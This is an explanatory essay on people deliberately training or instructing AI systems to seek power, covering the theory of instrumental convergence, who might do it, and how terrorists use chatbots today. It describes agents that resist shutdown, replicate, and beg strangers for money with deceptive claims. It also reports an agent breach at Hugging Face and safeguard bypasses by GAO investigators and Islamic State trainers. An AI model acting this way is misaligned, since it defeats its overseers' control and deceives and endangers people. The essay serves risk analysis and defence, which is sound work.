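# Deliberately strengthened power-seeking in AI systems: the threat from malicious actors and the defences

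## What it means to strengthen an AI's power-seeking on purpose

An AI system seeks power when it acts to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from interference beyond what its assigned task needs. Much AI safety research is about whether this behaviour could appear by accident in systems meant to be harmless, but someone could also produce it deliberately. Suppose a group gets hold of a capable AI model that ordinarily does office work and declines to help with crimes. The group trains it further until, left to run on its own, it gathers money, spends it on computers, cultivates people who can be useful to it, and works around anyone who tries to switch it off. The group may want a weapon under its own command, or it may want the system to run with nobody in command.

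Such a group is a misuser, meaning a person or group that deliberately uses or alters an AI system to cause harm. The group has mainly altered the model's disposition, which is how readily the model behaves in a certain way when it has the chance. Disposition is separate from ability, which the group did not need to add. The office model could already fill in a form to rent a server or write a persuasive letter.

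### How a model comes by its dispositions

Developers train a model to behave as it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a network of simple processing units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the model makes a mistake. These strengths are numbers called weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and alter it.

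Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The second stage includes fine-tuning, which trains the pre-trained model further, usually on far less data. Developers show the model examples of the answers they want, or reward some outputs and penalise others. The office model's tendency to refuse to help with crimes comes largely from this stage.

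A disposition is therefore stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned, and the procedure that put it there can also change it. That procedure works the same way whether a developer rewards caution or a misuser rewards its absence. The second stage also costs little compared with the first. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model. Those researchers were training skills, so their results do not settle how easily a tendency to seek power would change, but they do show that changing a model is much cheaper than building one.

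Training is also imprecise, for malicious actors as for everyone else. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old place. The researchers had rewarded it for collecting the coin, but it had learned to go to that place, which had earned the same reward during training.

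A model by itself only produces outputs. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser, memory and control of a computer, and lets it take many steps towards a goal without approving each one. An agent with a payment account can act on a disposition to gather money, while a chatbot with the same disposition can do little more than ask for it.

### Why power helps with almost any goal

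A model may come to seek power without any training aimed at power. The classic argument for this is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so if it picks the actions that best serve its goal, it will try to prevent that. It will also try to acquire more computing time, energy and material, because these would help it play, and its goal gives it no reason to care whether this harms others. Finally, it will try to keep its goal from being changed. Omohundro illustrates this with an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, which is close to the worst outcome judged by its original goal.

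He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". That qualification matters because someone misusing an AI can remove whatever counteracts them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in general terms in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations. Standard examples are staying in operation, gathering resources and acquiring information. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, groups most of these aims under power, since each leaves an agent better able to get what it wants.

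Tarsney also examines how much of the claim holds when it is stated precisely. He models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and the agent follows the strategy with the highest expected utility. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random without favouring any outcome. Roughly, an aim is convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it.

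L(t) is the set of lotteries open to the agent once it has entered branch t, and u(t) is the best expected utility among them. If L(t₁) contains everything in L(t₂), then u(t₁) ≥ u(t₂) for every utility function u, so keeping the extra options open never hurts the agent. But often each branch offers something the other lacks, and then it may be impossible to say which gives more power without knowing the agent's goal. Tarsney proves that no convergent aim ranks every set of options an agent might face. He concludes that the thesis is partly true and of limited use for prediction, but more useful when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

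Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks the step from "useful" to "pursued". Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, and yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To get from there to catastrophe one needs an agent so unconcerned with anything else that it would accept the disempowerment of humanity as the price of power, and Thorstad finds no good argument that developers will build one by accident. He put a well-known thought experiment to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best. Told to cure cancer as fast as possible, would it give every living human tumours to speed up the research? The model refused and gave moral reasons. (What a chatbot answers in conversation is thin evidence of what an agent would do, but the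 example makes his point clear.)

This objection is strong against the claim that power-seeking will arise by default, but much weaker against power-seeking that somebody wants, because the misuser deliberately makes true the premise that Thorstad finds unproven. Whatever restraint GPT-4o showed in that exchange came from its training, and further training can weaken it.

### Power for the controller and power against the controller

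The controller of an AI system is the person or organisation that runs it and can instruct, correct or stop it, whether legitimately or not. In the opening example, the group is the controller, and the system might seek power on the group's behalf or at its expense. A system acting on the group's behalf puts the money into accounts that the group can empty, and halts when the group tells it to. A system acting at the group's expense keeps money and computers where the group cannot reach them, or carries on after the order to halt. The same act can fit either case. For example, whether an agent that copies itself to a rented server is gaining power for its controller or at its controller's expense depends largely on who holds the server's password.

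The distinction matters for intervention. Police can stop a system that obeys the group by stopping the group, but a system that doesn't obey the group may carry on even after every member is arrested.

Omohundro's argument gives some reason to doubt that a malicious actor could choose to build a power-seeking AI that stays obedient. His chess robot resists anyone who tries to unplug it, and its owner is the person most likely to try. A system that fights off rivals and police but yields immediately to its own controller has a narrower disposition than the one Omohundro predicts, and a group that trains for the narrow disposition may end up with the broad one.

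### Loss of control by design

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The 2026 edition says that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Under this definition, a system that faithfully serves a criminal gang is a case of malicious use, however much damage it does, because somebody still controls it.

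The 2025 edition divides loss of control into passive and active forms. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them, either because the decisions are too fast or opaque to follow or because they have come to trust the systems. Competition can also push companies and governments to do this. In the active form, AI systems undermine control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. The report splits the active form by whether anyone designed or instructed the system to behave this way. Researchers have focused most on the unintended kind.

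The 2025 edition discusses the intended kind briefly. It warns that, without adequate safeguards, one motivated person with a sufficiently capable system might be able to cede control to it simply by instructing it to resist interference and ignore later requests. Possible motives it lists include wanting to cause harm and wanting to protect the system from outside interference. It also cites a founding figure of modern machine learning who holds that humanity "should not resist succession" by AI.

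In a single paragraph of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues state that an AI system could in principle undermine human control because someone designs or instructs it to do so. That person might have malicious intent or believe that less human control over AI would be a good thing. Some people may also try to remove restrictions on AI systems for ethical reasons as they grow emotionally attached to them. Bengio and colleagues regard it as highly uncertain how common these motives are and whether the people who have them would be able to act on them. This fairly describes the evidence on motives, but it offers little reassurance, because according to the 2025 edition one person might be enough.

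The 2026 edition also lists three requirements for any active loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. In an unintended loss of control, all three must arise without anyone wanting them to. A malicious actor can train or instruct the system to have the propensity. They can also choose the environment by deciding which accounts, tools and permissions the agent receives, so their main obstacle is capability.

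In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged that obstacle large, because they saw only early signs of the relevant capabilities, at levels too low for loss of control. By September there was new evidence. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) presents findings on an incident that summer from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel and chairs the Safety Report, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. People stopped the incident, and the Panel does not predict a severe loss of control. It traces the breach to neglected cybersecurity and, more worryingly,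 to training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Nobody there was trying to build a power-seeking system, but someone who was could start from agents at least as capable.

### Where the idea comes from

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) systematically covered the possibility that people might deliberately make an AI dangerous before today's language models existed. It sorted the ways a system could become dangerous by cause and timing. The cause could be someone's deliberate action, a mistake, the environment, or the system's own changes to itself, and each could operate before or after deployment, which makes eight pathways.

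Yampolskiy's "on purpose" category includes, before deployment, weapons, criminal software, and sabotage by anyone with access to a project, including janitors. After deployment, someone might lie to a safe system, order it to do harm, or hack it and change its goals. He also foresaw that some people would help an unsafe AI escape from a laboratory because they believed all intelligent beings should be free. The Safety Report named a similar motive a decade later.

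The line between before and after deployment has blurred since then, as Yampolskiy acknowledged it might. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and fine-tuning it resumes its development after release. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks drawn from earlier classifications, still took his scheme as its starting framework for sorting risks by cause.

Yampolskiy considered the deliberate pathways the most dangerous and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can include every other kind of flaw on purpose. He pointed out that a system that is dangerous by design also defeats a common objection to AI safety research, that the feared behaviours are side effects which might never appear. His argument about how bad such a system could be is sound, but it doesn't address how many people would want to build one and be able to.

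In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) looked specifically at AI made malevolent on purpose. They gave two reasons for studying it. Computer security depends on researchers publishing attacks as well as defences, because defenders who have never studied an attack are poorly prepared to stop it. They also knew of hundreds of papers proposing ways to make AI safe but none on how someone might make it malevolent, which left safety researchers without knowledge they needed. Pistono and Yampolskiy thought groups ranging from militaries to doomsday cults might be interested in creating such AI.

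The comparison with computer security is imperfect because a software company can usually repair a flaw once somebody reports it, but nobody can repair a model that strangers have already copied. Pistono and Yampolskiy partly allowed for this by promising to leave out any detail that would be useful to malicious actors, not obvious and not quickly fixable. They also asked other researchers to publish solutions before releasing problematic code. They hoped for a research programme, but nine years later the first Safety Report found little work on safeguards against intentional loss of control.

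## Who would build a power-seeking AI on purpose

Yampolskiy thought the deliberate pathways to dangerous AI were the worst, but nobody knows how many people would take them. Their motives help narrow the question, because someone who wants to free an AI from human rule needs a very different system from someone who wants a weapon, and would benefit far more from strengthening its disposition to seek power.

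### What each kind of misuser would gain

Most people who use AI to do harm want a tool. Armed groups today use it largely for jobs such as propaganda, and a group planning an attack would want a model that follows instructions. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers how people might use very advanced AI to wage war, impose totalitarian rule or arm terrorists, and judges cyberattacks and biological weapons the most worrying dangers in the near term. A group that wants a pathogen needs a model that knows enough biology and doesn't refuse to help. A model that also sought money and influence would be no more useful to it. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, since software that has broken into a network is more useful if it keeps its access when the defenders respond. But software that keeps its access only as far as the attack requires is doing its assigned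 task, not seeking power in the sense used here.

Other misusers, who might be rulers, factions planning a coup or heads of large companies, want power for themselves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how AI surveillance and censorship could let a very small group control a population without needing millions of willing officials. A system with a strong tendency to gather resources would suit such people well if everything it gathered went to them, but they would also have the most to lose if it didn't.

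A person who wants mass death has less need for an off switch, and a system that keeps itself running after the police arrest its makers is more useful to them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that releasing a capable rogue agent could cause mass destruction even if nobody told it to harm anyone. Power-seeking is only one route, however, because an obedient model that helps make a pathogen might lead to as many deaths.

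Power-seeking matters most to people who believe AI should be free of human rule, because they want it to resist shutdown. Hendrycks and colleagues trace this belief partly to accelerationism, an ideology that favours developing AI as fast as possible and opposes restrictions on it. They quote Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who has called it "speciesist" for humans to keep control of AI, and the AI scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton, who both expect humanity to lose its leading place and do not regret it. These quotations show that some influential people find the outcome acceptable, but not that any of them would release an AI to bring it about. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect emotional attachment to lead some people to demand autonomy for chatbots, as does the Safety Report.

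Finally, some developers have none of these aims but are careless. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study the prospect of agents that earn money, pay for their own computers and copy themselves without human involvement. They suggest that people might release such agents for profit or as an open-ended experiment, much as others once released Bitcoin. These developers may never think about power, but an agent that has to support itself lasts longer the better it is at gathering resources, so they have a reason to strengthen the same tendency that a malicious designer would want.

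### Would an attacker want an AI that might escape?

There is good reason to doubt that many attackers would strengthen an AI's power-seeking on purpose, because most of them have plans for after the attack. A faction that wants to govern a country must survive and be able to give orders, and an AI that might escape its control threatens both. On this view, a sensible attacker would choose the most obedient system available, and the danger from deliberate misuse would mostly come from AI doing what bad people tell it to do.

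Martin sets aside every scenario in which an AI clearly acts against its operators' decisions, treating it as a separate problem. This division is reasonable, but some cases involve both problems, such as a group that trains a system to seek power on its behalf and then loses control of it. A study of either problem alone can miss such a case.

Qu and colleagues give a commercial version of the same reasoning. They describe arrangements in which an agent's copies could keep all the money they earn, share a single wallet with the developer, or keep private wallets and pay the developer a kind of tax. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers want to profit. A shared wallet also lets the developer hinder the copies by taking the money out. The desire for profit would thus give developers some control over some agents, but they might not use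 it while the agents are making money.

Most attackers would avoid building a power-seeking AI because it could harm them too. But this only deters attackers who want to go on living in the world they have attacked and who understand what they have built. A few want destruction for its own sake. Others value an AI's autonomy and would see its escape as a success. Some of them may work at AI companies, where they would already have access to the weights. A background check that looks for violence or foreign loyalties could easily miss someone motivated by ideals.

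The objection probably fails most often because builders misjudge whether they can control the AI. If Omohundro is right, training an AI to be ruthless but loyal may make it ruthless without making it loyal. A secretive group has few people who can test for that, and its leader may not welcome bad news. Psychologists have linked narcissism and manipulativeness to a drive for power, so the people most eager to own such a system may be poor judges of whether they can control it.

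Some researchers who study malevolent actors add that a small mistake in giving an AI its aims could remove most of what was good about good aims but leave the cruelty of cruel ones intact. They also acknowledge reasons not to dwell on motive. Good security stops a thief whatever the thief wants, and publicity about malicious uses might give somebody the idea.

Even if few people are willing to release a power-seeking AI on purpose, one may still be released. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, the least cautious of them can decide the outcome for everyone. If n groups could each release such a system, and each does so independently with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a thousand groups and a probability of one in a thousand for each, this is about 63%.

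These numbers are only illustrative, and the real ones are very hard to estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues note that psychopaths and sociopaths make up around 3% of the population, but this is a poor guide to p, since almost none of them ever attempt a massacre. They also mention workers who lose their livelihoods to AI and want revenge, a group whose size isn't yet known. The value of n depends on how many people have both the skill and a capable enough model, and access controls can reduce it even when nobody can change people's motives.

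### The test case of Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group with apocalyptic aims and substantial resources. On 20 March 1995, five of its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring about 5,800. Hendrycks and colleagues say the motive was to bring about the end of the world. The cult had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and its members included university-trained chemists and biologists.

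Despite all that, the cult mostly failed. It tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but neither is known to have killed anyone, and the anthrax was a strain used in vaccines. It had more success with chemical weapons, and an earlier sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto killed eight people. But the plant it built to produce sarin by the tonne never worked as planned, and the batch used in the subway was impure and made in a hurry. The cult wanted the apocalypse and had the money to pursue it, but while it managed to commit mass murder, it came nowhere near its larger goal.

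Even Aum would probably have preferred an AI that took orders from its leader, Shoko Asahara. He expected his followers to survive the coming war and rule afterwards, and the cult had set up its own ministries in imitation of a government. It timed its subway attack partly to disrupt a police raid it expected. People who want everyone dead, themselves included, and can organise a weapons research programme must be even rarer than groups like Aum.

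Aum is an imperfect guide to AI misuse, and the differences could make a malicious group's task easier or harder. Aum had to manufacture a substance, and it repeatedly lacked the know-how to do so. A group that alters an AI model works on a file, which it can copy perfectly and experiment on in private until something works. The AI may even supply some of the expertise the group lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument about biological weapons, because they think AI assistants could greatly increase the number of people with the necessary skills.

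On the other hand, an AI released to gather power has to keep finding computers and money for months while companies and police try to shut it down, whereas a nerve agent has to work for only a few minutes. Aum was also unusually lucky that the authorities were slow to act against a registered religion. And because it is only one group, we can't tell from its record how often such people would succeed, only that they exist and can find money and scientists.

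### ChaosGPT

The first well-known attempt to set an AI agent against humanity came in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. An anonymous user bypassed a language model's safety filters and ran the model through AutoGPT, a free program that lets a model split a goal into steps and carry them out using the web and files. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the resulting agent, ChaosGPT, was told to "destroy humanity," "establish global dominance," and "attain immortality." It only gathered material on nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets.

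Hendrycks and colleagues attribute ChaosGPT's failure to its inability to form workable long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. AutoGPT also lost track of what it had already done, repeated the same subtask in a loop and built on its own mistakes, and each step cost its user money.

The user may have meant the orders as a joke, but an agent able to carry them out would have been just as dangerous. The possibility that it was a joke is therefore little reassurance about future agents.

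ChaosGPT is weak evidence about whether a model is disposed to seek power, because its user only instructed the model to pursue global dominance and did not retrain it. An agent that pursued that goal was following instructions. OpenAI also kept the weights and could have ended the experiment by closing an account. A group that has a model's weights can train the disposition into it, and the developer cannot stop the group by closing an account.

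AI systems have since improved in the abilities that ChaosGPT lacked. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes tests that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. Anthropic's researchers linked 15 television boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran a mid-sized model on them. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds.

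In a separate test, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated Android devices on an isolated network in four out of five trials. The researchers had left an entry point on the devices without a password, so they treat this result as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Still, ChaosGPT could do nothing like this, and the hardware in the first test cost less than many laptops.

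### Automaton and other agents that pay their own way

In February 2026 a developer who goes by the name Sigil announced *Automaton*, Conway Research's software for creating AI agents that are meant to run without anyone in charge. Its makers present it as the first AI that can pay its own costs, copy itself and improve without human help. According to them, each agent creates a cryptocurrency wallet, receives a founding instruction from its creator, and then repeatedly decides what to do, does it and checks the result. It pays for its own computing. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks. Near zero it looks for "any path to revenue", and at zero it stops. A successful agent can fund a copy, which gets its own wallet and founding instruction, and Conway Research expects "selection pressure" to decide which lines survive.

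The makers have also written a three-part "constitution" to guard against the obvious dangers. It forbids an Automaton to harm people, break into systems or deceive anyone, and ranks these duties above the Automaton's survival. An Automaton may earn money only through honest work. It can rewrite its own code but not the constitution, which it passes on to every copy, and its creator has the right to audit every change.

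These rules show that Conway Research doesn't want a rogue agent, but they are weaker than the word "constitution" suggests. The code is open, so anyone can run a version without them, and the right to inspect an agent's changes doesn't by itself give anyone the power to stop it. Selection pressure also works against the rules. If agents that earn more money produce more copies, a lineage that finds a profitable way around the rules will tend to outgrow those that follow them.

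Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the whole idea within days. He told Sigil that "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI was bad for the world, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. He said that for now it meant producing slop rather than solving useful problems for people.

It is unclear whether any Automaton supports itself, because Conway Research gives no earnings figures in its description and independent figures are lacking. SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* reports that about 4,500 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred the project within three months, but stars only show interest. Each Automaton also registers under a public standard for agent identities, but registrations are a poor measure of activity. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines that standard on three blockchain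 networks, where more than 170,000 agents had registered. Depending on the network, only 3% to 15% of them had a valid file listing at least one address where anyone could reach their services.

Qu and colleagues consider an agent self-supporting when E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is everything it spends in that period on models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Whoever owns the server can still switch off an agent that meets this condition. To be hard to stop, the agent must also start new copies faster than others can take them down.

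Automatons, as Conway Research describes them, seem weak on this second condition. They run on their makers' cloud service and use it to reach commercial models such as Claude and GPT, so a handful of companies could cut off their access.

Other agents have struggled to meet the first condition. In the first-person account *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, one agent reports spending $2,370 and earning $50. Two publishing platforms closed its accounts, and a marketplace for agents rejected every bid it made. Qu and colleagues cite a more successful agent that reportedly made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects, though newer models would probably do better.

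By September 2026, some agents were asking people for money. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes agents that people had set up on a service called iLands to run independently and take commissions. One of them, about 12 days old by its own account, had emailed a philosopher at Google DeepMind seeking freelance work to pay for its computing. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that other agents begged strangers for $20, said they would be shut down without it, and sometimes pretended to be children. It is unclear whether the agents or the people behind them came up with this. In either case, the sums were tiny, but pressure to stay in operation was already accompanied by deception, and this did not require anyone involved to want a power-seeking AI.

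Scientists and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research said that people could cause a loss of control by choosing to release highly autonomous systems. They cited Conway and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as signs that this was an imminent concern. In their view, these projects show that existing agents can pursue goals with a high degree of autonomy and even earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. They judged that current systems were not yet capable enough for a loss of control, but they reported credible fears that some AI systems might soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace" and called for work on guardrails.

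The warning has stronger support on people's motives than on agents' ability to fund themselves. Automaton shows that some people will openly, and with good intentions, build and publish agents meant to outlast human supervision. But an agent that receives a little cryptocurrency hasn't necessarily covered its costs, and the known accounts suggest that most fall far short. Qu and colleagues set the same condition for the spread of an agent's copies as applies to an invasive species, which is that they multiply faster than people can remove them. Conway Research has not published Automaton's rate of replication or removal.

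## What terrorist and extremist groups do with AI now

Unlike most developers who publish self-supporting agents, terrorist groups intend harm, and some have used AI for years. As far as anyone has shown, they only ask existing chatbots questions, which takes much less skill than altering a model. Until recently, the evidence of how much this helps them was mostly anecdotal.

### How Boko Haram uses chatbots

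The most detailed account of an active terrorist organisation using AI comes from interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria. Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed them in summer 2025 and early 2026, and reports in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that the members began using AI years ago. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. They came from both of the movement's main factions.

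The fighters used publicly available chatbots. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Members asked for help with planning attacks, designing explosives, fixing faulty weapons, keeping operations secret and learning from completed missions. Both factions set up specialist AI units and trained their members to use AI. Islamic State, to which one of the factions belongs, had reportedly taught Boko Haram commanders how to get round the chatbots' safeguards.

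The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter on AI's appeal: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Bomb-makers may not survive a mistake, so even modest advice is very valuable to them.

These interviews are good evidence of what the group did. Such people rarely talk to researchers, and MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports that Juelich had worked on the case for almost a decade. She interviewed each person about twice on average, so she could return to a subject and compare accounts. But an interview can't show how a weapon would have turned out without the chatbot's advice. The fighter who praised its accuracy may be right, or he may be crediting the chatbot with the results of his own growing experience.

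The interviewees had also left the movement and agreed to talk, so they may differ from those who stayed. Some may have exaggerated what they knew, and others may have played down what they did. Since their involvement ended in 2024, they can't describe how the group uses today's models, which are far more capable but may also have better safeguards. Boko Haram is a large, long-established movement with many commanders and specialists, so we may learn little from its methods about a cell of four people. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) notes that Juelich acknowledges limits to the study, and that AI's help today is in planning and troubleshooting.

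Islamic State's supporters look much less advanced in public. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke trace the supporters' use of AI from propaganda images in 2023 to a video in which a synthetic newsreader reported the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. The video started an argument about whether Muslims may use tools trained on unbelievers' data. In later videos, supporters blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect a ban on creating images of living beings.

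In June 2025 a magazine from Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan declared AI a personal religious duty, then withdrew the declaration. Its practical advice was mostly about privacy and choosing a chatbot, and it also suggested asking AI for business ideas such as a modest-fashion label. Broekaert and Clarke find that the writers had a shallow understanding of the technology. This seems to conflict with the reports that Islamic State has trained commanders in Nigeria, but both may be true, because a group writes its magazines for outsiders and has good reason to keep military training for its members.

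### What chatbots will give an attacker

Tests can provide a more exact record of a chatbot's answers than interviews, which depend on memory. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested the four most used services, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released publicly that November, covers two scenarios, a bombing with mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the investigators randomly assigned two services to each scenario.

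All four produced a plan in under 12 hours. In every case the service at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them viable. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but the services put it together within hours, which would otherwise take weeks or months.

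The published report includes replies from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. They largely said that they were continuing to refine their services to keep them secure (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). They did not indicate when their safeguards would be good enough. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans to hold hearings in the new year.

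Testing one scenario per service is enough to prove that safeguards can fail, but not to measure how often they do. GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Measuring how much time AI saves would also require a second team to do the same task with only a search engine. A plan that experts approve on paper may still fail when a frightened amateur tries to carry it out.

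Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works against terrorism online, ran a broader test. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (July 2026) gives results for 27 models and almost 2,500 prompts. The prompts covered 26 of about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation had identified. Each was a single question in English, with no second attempt after a refusal.

Its director, Hadley (2026), explains in *Guardrails Under Test* that 23 of the models were open-weight and four were closed, meaning they were available only through the developer's own service. Outsiders had removed the safeguards from two of the open-weight models. The testers looked for uplift, the difference between what a model provides and what a competent person could gather from public sources in a similar time. To estimate it, they had software run equivalent web searches and compared the results with the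 model's answer.

The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Around a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The share of requests the models complied with ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the reason the user gave, even though the technical content was the same.

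The models refused most reliably on the subjects where developers had most expected trouble. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. The last three subjects are more worrying for power-seeking, because an agent meant to survive outside anyone's control has to plan for itself and avoid detection.

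The averages include the two models without safeguards, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received an equal share of the prompts, leaving those two out would lower the share of responses that weren't outright refusals from 43% to about 39%. The sample also ranges from small models to large flagships. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, and the two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom. The test may understate the danger because it allowed only one question at a time and because a terrorist can try several models until one helps.

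In October the organisation reported results for more than 130 models, of which three in five failed. This does not mean that models had become worse since July, because the July figures count responses, whereas the October figure counts models. The October standard was also strict. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* explains that a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, however many other requests it refused.

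The October results also compare models before and after someone removed their safeguards. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 97 before and about 3 after, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026). Removing safeguards doesn't give a model new technical knowledge, so the drop reflects a change in its disposition. The altered model does what its user asks but doesn't seek power.

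### Why many researchers expect little change

Many terrorism researchers think the risk from generative AI is overstated. Terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to get, and have innovated by finding new uses for ordinary things. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA timed bombs with a small Swiss device that reminded motorists when their parking would run out. These researchers expect AI mostly to help terrorists do familiar work faster, and consider many of the feared uses still hypothetical.

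Earlier alarms support the sceptics. In 2009 President Obama warned that al-Qaeda and other terrorist groups wanted to launch cyberattacks on the United States. Seventeen years later, nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. The sceptics also worry that when governments spend time and money on imagined attacks, they have less left to prevent the ones that terrorists actually carry out, often with knives and vehicles.

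In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, also expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and groups with dependable methods have little reason to try new ones. A failed experiment wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and may expose it to surveillance. Attackers also fail through stress, inexperience and poor logistics, which AI can't remove. CSIS therefore expects less skilled attackers to become modestly more competent, with few additional highly sophisticated attacks.

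Juelich's interviews show that Boko Haram found an operational need for generative AI, which contradicts some sceptics' earlier belief that jihadists hardly used it because they had no such need. But her findings also support the sceptics' larger claim, since the fighters used ordinary chatbots to improve the kind of warfare they already knew. GAO's results also support it, since the services saved time but provided no new information.

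The sceptics are less convincing when they assume that groups will stay cautious. CSIS explains terrorists' conservatism largely by how much they lose when they fail, and the former fighter who feared trial and error valued AI because it reduced those losses. A group that can check an idea with a chatbot before risking a life on it has less reason to keep to what it knows. The long absence of terrorist cyberattacks may also be a poor guide to the future, because for most of that time an attacker needed skilled people.

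Hadley uses the sceptics' own criteria to argue that a preference for simple, available tools should make people more worried. A model without safeguards on a private computer is cheap, easy to adapt and hard to detect, and no company can close the user's account. His argument is convincing for small models but much less so for the largest ones, which are neither cheap to run nor simple to set up.

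He also points to more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The count leaves little doubt that attackers use AI, but it doesn't show how many of the deaths would have happened without it.

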